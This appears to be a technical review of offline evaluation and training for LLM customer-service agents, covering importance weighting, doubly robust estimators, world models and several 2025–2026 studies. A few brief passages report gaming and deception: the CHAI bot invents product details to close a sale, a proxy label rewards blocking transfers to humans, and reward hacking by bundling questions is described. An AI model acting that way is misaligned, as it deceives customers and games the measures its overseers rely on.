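$$w(e) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(e)}{p_{\text{log}}(e)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

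The target can then be written as an average over the log:

$$V(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \sum_e p_{\text{log}}(e)\,w(e)\,r(e) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i.$$

*Importance weighting*, also called importance sampling, estimates a candidate agent's results from conversations handled by another agent, the logging agent. It needs no model of the customer, but it does need both agents' probabilities for every recorded action. The logging agent must sometimes have taken each action the candidate would take, a condition called coverage. Hidden reasons for the logging agent's choices must not have influenced the outcome. Customers must also still behave, and tools and rules still work, as they did when the company recorded the conversations.

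The problem comes from multiplying the probability ratios over turns. Suppose the logging agent chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 10 turns, while the candidate always picks the first. A logged conversation has weight $(1/0.5)^{10} = 1{,}024$ if the logging agent picked the first action every time, and weight 0 otherwise. Of 10,000 logged conversations, about 10 are usable.

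If seven of those 10 ended well, the estimate is $7 \times 1{,}024 / 10{,}000$, or 72 percent. An eighth success would raise it to 82 percent, and 10 successes would give an impossible 102 percent. With a true success rate of 70 percent, the standard error is about 27 percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 percent and cuts the standard error to about 15 points, but introduces a small bias. A standard error of 15 points is still far too large for choosing between two versions of an agent.

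More of the log is useful for evaluating a candidate that differs less from the logging agent. The table shows how many equally weighted conversations the 10,000 logged ones are equivalent to, calculated as $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$.

| How often the candidate picks the first action | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6,760 | 4,560 |
| 80% | 460 | 21 |
| 90% | 71 | less than 1 |
| 100% | 10 | less than 1 |

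Importance weighting therefore works best for small changes. If a company changes one decision and leaves the agent otherwise identical, the ratio is 1 at every other turn and the weights stay moderate. A new model or a rewritten prompt usually changes the probabilities at every turn.

### Value models and doubly robust estimates

The alternative is to predict outcomes instead of reweighting them. A value model $\hat{Q}(h,a)$ can be trained for this purpose with a small change to the update used in offline learning. Where that update takes the best available action at the next turn, evaluation averages over what the candidate would do:

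$$\hat{Q}(h_t,a_t) \leftarrow \hat{V}(h_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{V}(h) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h)\,\hat{Q}(h,a).$$

At the last turn, the recorded outcome $r$ replaces $\hat{V}(h_{t+1})$. The candidate's estimated result is the average of $\hat{V}$ over customers' opening messages.

Lubis and colleagues trained a model of this kind on 8,438 conversations in which one person played a booking assistant and another the customer. They gave it the customer's goal as an extra input, which is safe because only the evaluator receives it. For each reply, they ran the model several times with parts of the network randomly switched off and kept the lowest prediction. These estimates agreed better with human users' judgements than the usual success measure did.

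A value model uses every conversation, so its estimates vary much less than importance-weighted ones. But the model must be accurate even for actions that are rare in the log, and the calculation provides no way to check this.

A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two methods. It starts from the value model's prediction and adds a weighted average of the model's errors on the log. For a single decision,

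$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat{V}(h_i) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat{Q}(h_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

In the example with 1,000 conversations, the model might correctly predict 40 percent success for carrying on but predict only 60 percent for asking, when the true rate is 70. The model alone would then estimate the candidate's success rate as $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 40 = 56$ percent. In the 200 conversations where the agent asked, the model's predictions are on average 10 points too low. Weighting these errors by 4 and averaging over all 1,000 conversations adds 8 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 64 percent.

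If the model is right but the weights are wrong because the company mistakenly believes the logging agent asked in 40 percent of cases, the estimate is still 64 percent. The model's errors average zero for each action, so the correction is zero. If both are wrong in these ways, the correction adds only 4 points and the estimate is 60 percent. The name therefore means that the method tolerates errors in either the model or the weights, but not in both.

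Confidence intervals have a stricter requirement. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on scoring language models, the standard condition is that the errors in the two parts together shrink fast enough as data accumulate. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

Over several turns the formula becomes

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat{V}(h_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{1:t}\big(\hat{V}(h_{t+1}) - \hat{Q}(h_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

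where $w_{1:t}$ is the product of the ratios up to turn $t$ and $r$ again stands in for $\hat{V}$ after the last turn. The product of ratios is back. It now multiplies the model's errors instead of whole outcomes, which helps if the errors are small, but a weight of 1,024 can still swamp everything else.

### Why free text makes this harder

A language model chooses among all possible texts, so any particular reply usually has a low probability. If the logging agent gives each word of a 50-word reply a probability of 0.7, the whole reply has a probability of about 1 in 56 million. This would do no harm if the candidate gave the reply a similar probability, but small differences in the probability of each word multiply. If the candidate gives every word a probability 10 percent higher than the logging agent did, ten such replies receive a weight of $1.1^{500}$, or about $5 \times 10^{20}$.

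The probabilities often weren't recorded. Providers of commercial models may not reveal them, and human staff have none to record. A developer can instead train a model to imitate the logging agent and use that model's probabilities, but its errors then affect every weight.

Formulas based on text probabilities also treat different wordings of the same action as different actions. "I've refunded the 20 euros" and "Your 20 euros are on their way back" mean the same thing to the customer, but a candidate that usually produces the first wording may give the second almost no probability. A log with the second wording then appears to lack coverage of the candidate's action, even though it contains that action.

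One remedy is to evaluate broad kinds of action instead of exact texts. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) classified each of a health coach's replies by which tool it used, if any, and whether the answer was concise or detailed. This left eight combinations, whose probabilities they could estimate from the log. They capped the weights at 50. Because they evaluated each turn separately, they make no claim about the value of whole conversations.

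In their results, the ranking of the rules depended on how the outcome was defined. Always using a tool had the best combined score, 0.304 against 0.044 for never using one, but it ranked last of four rules on the unweighted score for tool results and engagement. It also appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. These results come from only seven students, and the 95 percent interval for the 0.304 score ran from 0.001 to 0.524.

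Another approach learns the weights without estimating the logging agent's probabilities. In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) train a network to estimate how much more often a given history and reply would occur with the candidate than in the log. Because the history contains everything said so far, the true ratio is the same product as before. Any gain must therefore come from the pre-trained language model inside the network, which can treat similar histories alike. Jiang, Dai and colleagues tested the method on flight booking and small talk, and found that its estimates agreed more closely with human scores than those of older methods. They acknowledge that accurate estimates are possible only if the ratio is not too large.

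### Simulating the candidate's conversations with a diffusion model

Two methods from 2026 do not use reply probabilities as weights. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a *world model*, which predicts how the environment responds to an agent's actions. In customer service, the environment would be the customer and the company's tools. The candidate agent then acts inside this simulation.

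The world model represents each message or page as a list of 64 numbers. In training, the developers add random noise to the list for the next observation, and a network learns to remove it, given the history and the agent's action. Diffusion models, best known from image generators, work this way. In evaluation, the network turns pure noise into a new observation in 50 steps. An adapter converts the result into a form the candidate can read, the candidate acts, and the cycle repeats until the model predicts that the episode has ended. Another part of the network predicts the score, and the estimate is the average predicted score over 32 or 64 simulated episodes.

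Liu and colleagues also steer the simulation towards observations that make the candidate's later actions likely. Their derivation starts from importance weighting but drops the logging agent's probabilities. They state that the result is still exact if the world model is perfect, but this doesn't follow in general. If the logging agent picks an action 90 percent of the time and the candidate picks it 50 percent of the time, multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling gives 90 percent, not the candidate's 50. In customer service, the steering could produce simulated customers who say what the candidate is best prepared to answer, whereas a real customer's reply depends only on the conversation so far. In the experiments, however, removing the steering made the rankings worse.

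The tests covered four text environments: answering questions by search, school science experiments, household chores and a simulated web shop. None involved a service conversation. The logs held between 256 and 744 episodes, and the agents that produced them succeeded in only 3.5 to 12.5 percent of those episodes. Most comparisons ranked five versions of one trained model, set to take a random action 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the time.

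Liu and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimated order matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated. The world model averaged 0.82 over six comparisons, with a low of 0.67. Among the older methods, importance weighting normalized by the sum of the weights averaged 0.48, two kinds of value model averaged 0.10 and −0.07, doubly robust estimation averaged −0.15, and plain importance weighting averaged −0.61. The weights in these tests spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and Liu and colleagues attribute even the 0.48 partly to rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

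Ranking five versions by their share of random actions is easy, and five data points provide weak statistical evidence. In one household comparison, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.91 to 1. In the other, single runs gave correlations from −0.50 to 1, and the reported 0.80 appeared only after the estimates were averaged over five runs.

The absolute estimates were far off. The table shows the first household comparison.

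| Share of random actions | True success rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.3% | 55.4% |
| 25% | 9.7% | 54.7% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 53.7% |
| 75% | 0% | 53.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 54.1% |

An agent that never succeeded received an estimated success rate of 54 percent. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues repeated the rare successful episodes five times in training and gave successes extra weight when training the score predictor. A company could not use such estimates to decide whether an agent is good enough to deploy. It also could not identify a poor world model from its prediction errors on held-out data, because those errors were not consistently related to the accuracy of the final estimates.

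### Matching old replies to new ones

In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) consider a different situation, in which the company has human labels for old replies and can generate as many new replies as it likes, but has no labels for the new ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* describes this as the normal case for language models, because text is easy to generate but expensive to grade. The earlier *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) also proposed ways to reuse old labels for a new model, but Xiang and colleagues note that it focuses on ranking replies rather than measuring the quality of each one.

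OTROPE first has one or more language models judge all the new replies. It then corrects the average score with the judges' errors on the old ones:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat{g}(\text{new}_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat{g}(\text{old}_i)\big).$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the judges' score, $r_i$ is the human label and $w_i$ is a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The formula has the doubly robust form, but the weights come from similarity of meaning. A separate model converts each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The program then chooses the weights that let it move the old replies onto the new ones with the smallest total of distance times amount moved, which is an *optimal transport* problem. An old reply that resembles many new ones gets a large weight, even if the wording differs.

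With enough data, the method gives the right answer if the judges are accurate, in which case the weights hardly matter. It also gives the right answer if the old replies cover the kinds of reply the new model gives and the judges make similar errors on similar texts. That last condition is questionable for service replies, because "we can refund this" and "we can't refund this" may have similar representations. Liu and colleagues cite this problem with negation to explain why they trained their own text representation.

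Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on two public collections of replies to single prompts, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They used it to estimate how often people preferred a model's reply to an opponent's. In Chatbot Arena, the labelled replies came from Koala-13B, an early open model, and the targets were GPT-4, which won 75.5 percent of its comparisons, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which won 60.7 percent. The main tests used between 1,400 and 1,600 labels from the log. Five small language models judged the replies, and the table gives the average error in percentage points when they decided by majority vote.

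| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans, mixed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 26.3 | 27.3 | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 12.3 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 9.3 |
| Judges corrected by their average error on old replies | 9.7 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 10.8 |
| One large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.4 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 22.8 |
| OTROPE | 6.6 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Reply probabilities were unavailable here, so a classifier estimated the ratios for the weighting methods. OTROPE had the lowest average error in every column, but its results varied more between repetitions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its average error was 8.8 points, with a standard deviation of 8.3. With a simpler text representation based on word counts, the ordinary doubly robust estimate had a slightly lower error than OTROPE for GPT-4 when the judges voted (10.5 points against 11.4).

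Weak overlap between the old and new agents' replies remains a problem. In a simulation with almost no overlap, the true value was about 11.5. Importance weighting estimated practically zero, and OTROPE was still off by 6.2 on average.

Neither test collection consists of service conversations, and Xiang and colleagues leave exchanges of several turns to future work. A company could apply the method to single replies, such as answers to emails. Beyond the first reply, it needs a customer to respond before it can generate more of the candidate's conversation, so it can no longer produce new text easily.

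### Scoring one turn at a time

*Next-turn scoring* doesn't need a customer to answer the candidate. The program shows the candidate a recorded history, asks for its next reply, scores that reply, and moves on to the next recorded history. The score may measure agreement with what the staff did, as in *TeleTune*'s checks on its written procedures, or come from a judge. The method needs no weights and can use every turn in the log.

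The result is the average quality of the candidate's replies when it continues from conversation histories the logging agent produced. These histories are right for the opening reply, since the agent has not yet influenced the conversation. The method is also a reasonable test of decisions that end the agent's part, such as choosing the department for a transfer. From the second turn on, it does not measure compounding error, because the candidate never has to continue from its own mistakes.

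Next-turn scoring can rank two agents in the wrong order because it doesn't measure how often they repair their mistakes. For example, agent A makes a mistake in 2 percent of turns and repairs 20 percent of its mistakes, while agent B makes a mistake in 4 percent of turns but repairs 90 percent. Next-turn scoring puts A ahead, 98 percent to 96 percent. But in a live conversation of 15 turns, the chance of finishing without an unrepaired mistake is $(1-0.016)^{15}$, or 79 percent, for A, and $(1-0.004)^{15}$, or 94 percent, for B.

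Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside customer service. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, they compared a small language model before and after reinforcement learning on whole episodes. They put both versions in identical situations, sampled 16 actions from each and scored them. In a programming task, the score was the share of automated tests that the code passed. In a game of crossing a frozen lake, they could calculate the exact value of every move.

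The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8 percent of programming situations and 42.8 percent of game situations, and its average score was no higher than the untrained version's. Yet it succeeded more often over whole episodes, and its advantage appeared after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action just before the test, the trained version chose better in 67.3 percent of programming situations and 65.7 percent of game situations. When it continued from there, it solved 38.5 percent of the programming tasks and 51.3 percent of the games, compared with 22.9 and 38.6 percent for the untrained version.

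In the programming task, the score for whole episodes rose by 0.331 during training while the average score per step fell by 0.097, so a developer relying on next-turn scores would have stopped this training early. But the trained version's lead shrank, and in some tasks disappeared, when the agents had few turns. In customer service, the number of turns depends on the customer's patience, so an agent that makes mistakes and then recovers may do worse with real customers than in a test that lets it continue.

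Next-turn scoring is more informative when some of the conversation histories contain mistakes. Developers can take these histories from failed conversations or insert the mistakes themselves, as Zhu and colleagues did. They still have to guess which mistakes the candidate agent will make and how often.

### When the outcome in the log is wrong

Every estimator here takes the recorded outcome $r$ as given. If $r$ is a customer rating, most conversations may have none, and the customers who leave one may differ from the rest. Suppose an agent resolves 700 of 1,000 cases, and 10 percent of customers whose case was resolved leave a rating, compared with 30 percent of those whose case was not. If ratings match results, 70 of the 160 ratings are good, so the success rate estimated from ratings is 44 percent when the true rate is 70 percent.

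In Ozolcer and Bae's study of the health coach, users rated 280 of 350 replies (80 percent), and a model could partly predict which ones. Given one rated and one unrated reply, the model would pick out the rated one about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The unrated replies were therefore not a random sample, although this alone doesn't show whether their ratings would have been higher or lower. The participants had agreed to take part in a study and rated most replies, so they are a poor guide to customers of an ordinary service, most of whom don't leave ratings.

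Ozolcer and Bae account for missing ratings by dividing each rated reply's contribution to the doubly robust correction by its estimated probability of being rated. If replies of a certain kind are rated half the time, each rating counts double. This works if satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to rate replies that look alike in the log. In the example of 1,000 cases they are not, and nobody can detect the difference from the log because it lacks the outcomes of customers who gave no rating.

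Paid raters can fill gaps in the recorded conversations, but they may judge differently from real users. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes a chatbot later deployed in Google Assistant, notes that raters might continue a conversation after it turns awkward, when a real user might leave. It also suggests that raters may favour replies that are good in the moment over those that help the conversation later.

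Many services instead count a conversation as resolved if it ends without a transfer to a person. That label is always available, but it also counts conversations in which the customer gave up. Suppose the current agent completes 800 of 1,000 conversations without a transfer, solving the problem in 650 while the customer gives up in the other 150. A candidate that makes it harder to reach a person might complete 880 without a transfer but solve only 600. A perfect off-policy estimate based on this label would show an improvement from 80 to 88 percent, even though the share of problems solved would fall from 65 to 60 percent.

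To detect this, the company needs a better label for at least a random sample of conversations, which it could get by asking customers a week later whether their problem is solved. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends collecting new trusted labels for each new agent, because an easily collected score that matched these labels for the old agent may not match them for the next. Before deployment, graders can supply the labels by judging the new agent's replies to recorded or simulated customers. The company can observe whether real customers give up on the new agent only once it serves them.

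## Experiments that train models on recorded conversations

Several research groups have trained models using only a fixed set of recorded conversations, and most report that the models improved. How useful these results are for customer service depends on whose conversations were used for training and whether the trained models were then tested in new conversations.

### Early methods

Jaques and colleagues collected their records by putting more than 40 chatbots online for people to talk to. They considered explicit ratings a burden on users, so they rewarded a bot's reply when the user's next message showed laughter, positive sentiment or wording similar to the bot's. The penalty for departing from a general language model kept the bots fluent during this training. People chatted with each trained bot for at least six turns before rating it, so the reported improvement was measured in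 new conversations.

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) studies a task with a measurable goal, selling second-hand goods. Its data come from pairs of crowd workers who haggled over items from 6,682 online advertisements. The bot plays the seller. For each sale, it scores 10 times the ratio of the sale price to the asking price, so a sale at 80 percent of the asking price scores 8 points. It loses 20 points if the negotiation ends in a rejection.

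To keep the value model from picking unseen replies that it overrates, Verma and colleagues let a language model, GPT-2 fine-tuned on the negotiations, narrow the choice. It proposes five replies, the program draws five prices, and the value model scores the 25 combinations. The bot picks one at random, with high scores more likely. In training, the value update also considers only proposed actions:

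$$\hat{Q}(h_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{i \le N}\, \hat{Q}(h_{t+1},a_i), \qquad a_i \sim \mu(\cdot \mid h_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\mu$ supplies the $N$ proposals. The bot got better prices and closed more deals than bots from earlier reinforcement-learning methods.

One of its conversations shows that a reward based on price does not measure whether the bot tells the truth. The advertisement for a used iPhone mentioned neither a charger nor the phone's age, but the bot told the buyer that the phone came with a charger and that it had bought the phone new from the Apple store and used it for only a month. A service agent rewarded only for closing cases could learn to make things up in the same way.

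More recent methods mostly no longer estimate how much a reply will help over the rest of the conversation. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the possible questions are practically unlimited, that estimates for unrecorded questions are unreliable, and that pessimistic corrections to those estimates are hard to tune. Its method and the other recent ones instead derive a target or score for each individual reply, either from the recorded conversation or from a second model.

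### Whose conversations, and which test

Wei and colleagues trained on conversations in which licensed pharmacists advised people about over-the-counter medicines. *MindFlow+* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from online shops. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users' reactions to a model's answers. In *AgentBrew*, an agent produced its own records by exploring software. *SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused other researchers' published runs on benchmark tasks.

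| Training records | Test of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists with real customers | Single replies to held-out histories; a larger version also served real users for four weeks |
| Shop staff with real customers | Replies to 150 recorded queries, scored by a language model |
| A model with simulated users | Replies to new requests, scored by each dataset's own measures |
| An agent exploring software | Complete new runs, checked by a program |
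| Published benchmark runs | Complete new runs in simulated environments |

The two groups with real customer records relied mainly on held-out records for testing, while the groups that measured complete new runs used data with no customers in it. Only the four-week test used a trained model with real customers, and it has no published result for the control group.

### Taking the target from the rest of the conversation

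The pharmacists' task is to gather enough about a customer's symptoms to recommend a medicine. Wei and colleagues call their method Learn-to-Ask. It has four steps:

1. A program cuts each conversation before every turn by the pharmacist, which gives a history and the rest of the conversation.
2. A language model reads both parts and lists the relevant facts that the customer supplied later and that the history doesn't yet contain.
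3. If the list has entries, the target decision is to continue. If it is empty, the target is to stop.
4. The model in training writes five candidate replies to the history, each a question or a stop signal, and a grading model scores them against the list and the target decision.

Suppose a customer writes, "I have a cold and a bad cough." The pharmacist then learns that there is no fever and that the cough brings up yellow phlegm. The list contains fever, type of cough and colour of phlegm, and a question about any of the three counts as relevant. Imitation would reward only the question about fever, because the pharmacist happened to ask it first.

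The reward for a candidate is

$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a) + \Omega.$$

Here $R_s$ is 1 if the decision to continue or stop matches the target and 0 otherwise. $R_a$ is 1 for a question that asks directly about an item on the list, 0.5 for a closely related question and 0 for an irrelevant one, and $\beta$ sets the weight of question quality. With $\beta = 1$, these three kinds of question earn 2, 1.5 and 1 points when the target is to continue. Any question asked after the pharmacist has stopped earns nothing. The last term, $\Omega$, adds at most 1 point for correct form, which requires a message that asks a question to ask only one. Without this term, the model could put many questions in one message to improve its chances of asking about something on the list.

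Training raises the probability of candidate responses that score above the average for the same conversation history. No customer answers these candidates, so the learning stays offline. To keep the two helper models accurate, Wei and colleagues adjusted the models' prompts until the extracted lists and the scores agreed with small sets that people had checked.

The experiment used 1,600 conversations for training and 400 for testing, and compared the method with imitation and with preference training, which makes a preferred reply more probable relative to a rejected one. The table shows two measures, both as shares of turns, for models with 7 and 32 billion weights. "Well-aimed questions" is how often the model asked directly about an item on the list when it rightly continued. "Correct stops" is how often it stopped when there was nothing left to learn.

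| | Well-aimed questions, 7B | Correct stops, 7B | Well-aimed questions, 32B | Correct stops, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 16% | 13% | 52% |
| Imitation | 8% | 74% | 11% | 87% |
| Preference training | 5% | 36% | 4% | 87% |
| Learn-to-Ask | 41% | 93% | 37% | 88% |

Imitation taught the models when to stop but made their questions worse. The larger model's 87 percent with preference training is misleading because that model also stopped at 48 percent of the turns where it should have continued. Without the reward for stopping, the smaller model stopped correctly only 2 percent of the time, and without the reward for questions, only 19 percent of its questions were well aimed.

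The comparison favours Learn-to-Ask. The test measures almost exactly what the method rewards during training, and the same 32-billion-weight model extracts the lists and grades the replies in both training and testing. The comparison also used a weak version of preference training, in which the rejected replies were deliberately irrelevant to the conversation. The model could therefore learn to tell relevant questions from irrelevant ones, but not good questions from better ones.

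Pharmacists ask almost everyone about allergies, pregnancy and other medicines. Wei and colleagues left these routine items out of the lists because a model could otherwise earn rewards by asking about pregnancy in every conversation. As a result, the model gets no reward for asking about pregnancy even when the answer determines which medicine is safe. The omission may also partly explain imitation's poor score, since a model that copies a pharmacist's question about allergies gets no credit for it. Wei and colleagues suggest that future versions penalise any conversation that ends without a critical safety question.

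### The four-week live test

Wei and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on more than 100 times as much data, covering ten times as many medical conditions, and put it into a medication service with thousands of users a day. For four weeks, a large share of users got this model, while a control group got the previous one.

The new model gathered complete information in 93 percent of cases, and 88 percent of its questions counted as good. These figures suggest that it still performed well with real users, who could answer in ways the recorded customers never did. However, Wei and colleagues give no figures for the control group, so the test doesn't show whether the new model was better than the old one.

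The most striking result is a purchase rate 1.87 times that of a service run by people, but this comparison uses historical data from the human service, not the control group. The two groups of customers may have differed in their complaints, the season, the prices they saw or how easily they could buy after the conversation, any of which could change the purchase rate.

Purchases are also a questionable measure of medical advice. An adviser who sells cough syrup to someone who should see a doctor raises the purchase rate, while one who correctly tells a customer to wait a few days lowers it. Wei and colleagues conclude that their offline measures predict success in live use, but one model's good results on both kinds of measure aren't enough to show this. Testing it would require comparing several models to see whether those with better offline scores also do better with real users.

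### Marking good and bad replies in shop conversations

Gong and colleagues trained small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, to serve customers of online shops. They added background on the shop and its products to each recorded conversation, then enriched the records in two ways.

The first was to insert tool use. A language model wrote out reasoning steps and calls to four tools, which look up products, recommend them, compare them and describe customers' pictures. The second was to pair each customer query with several replies and put a mark before each reply, 1 for a preferred reply and 0 for a poor one. The model then trains by ordinary imitation on

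$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the mark. It therefore learns what both kinds of reply look like, and a developer can ask it for the kind marked 1. This idea comes from the Decision Transformer, an earlier method that treats reinforcement learning as predicting the next item in a sequence.

The *AI Contribution Ratio* is the number of appropriate AI messages divided by all messages from the AI and human staff. In the experiment, a language model judged replies to 150 real queries, so the ratio amounts to the share of replies it judged appropriate. The model was also given the human agent's reply, and Gong and colleagues refined its prompt until its judgments matched a small hand-labelled set.

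| Training records | 0.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with background | 35.3% | 58.0% |
| Plus tool steps | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| Plus marked replies | 66.7% | 72.7% |
| Plus both | 72.7% | 94.0% |

The collapse after adding tool steps alone happened because shop staff often wrote "please wait" or "I can't help with that", and the models learned to call a tool and then say the same. "Please wait" makes sense from a person who is about to look something up, but an AI agent that already has the result should give it to the customer. Once the marks separated such replies from useful ones, adding the same tool steps raised the larger model from 72.7 to 94 percent.

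There is little evidence beyond that. With 141 of 150 replies accepted, the 95 percent interval for the acceptance rate is about 89 to 97 percent. The 7-billion-weight model also did well on conversations from a second shop without further training, with 27 of 30 replies accepted, but that interval is wider, at about 74 to 97 percent. Gong and colleagues don't report how many conversations they trained on. No customer saw the new replies, and the test didn't measure whether problems were solved or tool calls were correct.

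### Learning from users' corrections

Shop staff or hired annotators can mark replies, but users also comment on them unprompted. Wang and colleagues built UNO, a system that uses these comments. In one example, a user asks for a journalistic report on an academic paper, then complains that the result is too technical and that readers won't see the technology's social impact. The system extracts two rules from the complaint: use accessible language, and emphasise real-world impact. The model rewrites its answer to follow the rules, and the new and old answers form a pair for preference training.

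Some comments are wrong. If customers insist that they have 30 days to return an item, they may know a rule that the model doesn't, or they may be mistaken. Wang and colleagues point out that the model can't reliably tell which, because the comment contradicts what it believes in both cases. Their system therefore handles surprising comments more cautiously:

1. It groups conversations by the similarity of both the requests and the extracted rules.
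2. For each group, the model predicts the rules from the requests alone. The distance between predicted and extracted rules measures how surprising the comments are.
3. If the distance is small, the system trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to answer such requests directly. It keeps the adapter only if a judge prefers its answers to the original model's in more than 53 percent of comparisons.
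4. For the other groups, it trains an adapter that criticises a draft, and the unchanged model revises its own answer.

A new request goes to the nearest group, or to the original model if no group is close enough. The judge in step 3 is the original model, with the extracted rules in its prompt. A mistaken belief could therefore pass the check if many customers share it and the model judges it plausible. A company would need to compare the rules with its own policy before using them.

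One reason Wang and colleagues give for the system is that logs often come from an older model than the one being trained. Their experiments didn't include this mismatch, because the simulated users responded to each model's own answers. The table gives results for a model with 8 billion parameters on four sets of tasks. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| | Short request, long answer | Short request, short answer | Long request, long answer | Long request, short answer |
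|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.4 | 72.4 | 63.4 | 46.9 |
| Imitation on all pairs | 70.0 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 48.8 |
| Preference training on all pairs | 70.4 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 47.1 |
| UNO | 77.1 | 76.3 | 64.2 | 50.0 |

UNO scored highest throughout, but its lead over the untrained model was statistically significant only for short requests. Training one model on all pairs made it worse in two of the four result columns. With a 14-billion-parameter model, preference training cut the score for long requests with short answers from 46.5 to 32.6, while UNO raised it to 52.6. Jiang and colleagues also saw both imitation and preference training collapse at Keeta.

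Much of the benefit came from grouping by kind of request. Without grouping, UNO's score for short requests with long answers fell from 77.1 to 71.0, below the untrained model's score. The system formed only two to four groups in each set, so even a coarse division was enough to raise the score above the untrained model's. Retrieving the extracted rules and adding them to the prompt, without training, lowered scores for both kinds of short request.

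These tasks come from public datasets, and each requires one good answer. They don't test whether an agent can keep a conversation moving toward its goal or use a refund tool correctly.

### Getting something out of failed runs

Records of tool use contain many failures. In *AgentBrew*, an agent explored copies of three applications: the code-sharing site GitHub, the notes and documents app Notion, and the database PostgreSQL. It invented tasks from what it found and attempted them, producing about 8,500 runs. The agent failed at the original task in most runs, so the method rewrites each instruction to match what the agent did.

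Even then, some steps contribute nothing. The method therefore gives each step $t$ a credit for how much it helps a reference model guess the rebuilt instruction $\hat{I}$:

$$w_t = \log p(\hat{I} \mid \text{steps } 1,\ldots,t) - \log p(\hat{I} \mid \text{steps } 1,\ldots,t-1).$$

Suppose the rebuilt instruction is "report the status of the Merchant B order". Its log-probability might be −40 at the start, −38 after a search that returns nothing, −12 after the agent looks up that order and −13 after a pointless second lookup. The credits are the changes between these values, which are 2, 26 and −1. The method sets negative credits to zero and scales the rest so that the largest in each run is 2, which gives 0.15, 2 and 0. These numbers multiply the terms of the imitation objective, so the model learns mainly from the successful lookup.

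In complete new runs, the 32-billion-parameter model completed 9.5 percent of tasks before training and 18.2 percent after it. When trained to imitate the raw runs, it completed 10.3 percent, and when trained to imitate only the runs that a language model judged successful, it completed 12.3 percent. On Notion, the judge rejected nearly all runs, and the model trained on the remainder completed no test tasks. Training with rebuilt instructions raised the completion rate on Notion to 14.2 percent, compared with 7.1 percent when training kept the original instructions.

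The reported average is 18.2 percent, but the results for the three applications (21.4, 14.2 and 23.8 percent) average 19.8. The percentages also move in steps of about 4 or 5 points, which suggests that each application had fewer than 30 test tasks and that the whole improvement would be only about eight more completed tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger general model, completed 57.1 percent of tasks without such training, so a company that can use a better model may gain more by switching than by training a weaker one.

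*AgentBrew* leaves service logs to future work, and two problems would arise with them. A rebuilt instruction can turn a violation of company policy into a good example. A refund outside the permitted period, for instance, becomes a successful case of "refund this order". Required steps may also receive too little credit. Checking a customer's identity, which the agent must never skip, could earn almost none because it reveals little about what the customer wants.

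### Learning a new task without losing the old ones

If a company trains its agent to imitate conversations about refunds and later does the same with deliveries, the second round of training can damage what the model learned in the first, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Diao and colleagues tested a method that reduces this forgetting without letting the agent act during training.

The method takes a recorded history and has a small "student" model write eight replies. A larger "teacher" model then scores each one by how much more probable it finds the action than the student did:

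$$s_i = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_i \mid h) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a_i \mid h), \qquad A_i = s_i - \bar{s}.$$

Subtracting the group's average $\bar{s}$ helps when the history is unfamiliar to the teacher. If three replies should score −3, −5 and −7 but the teacher's scores are all 10 points too low, the differences from the average are still 2, 0 and −2. The subtraction can't correct a wrong ranking of the replies. Training also uses the teacher's scores for individual words, and penalises faulty formatting and exact repetition of the previous action.

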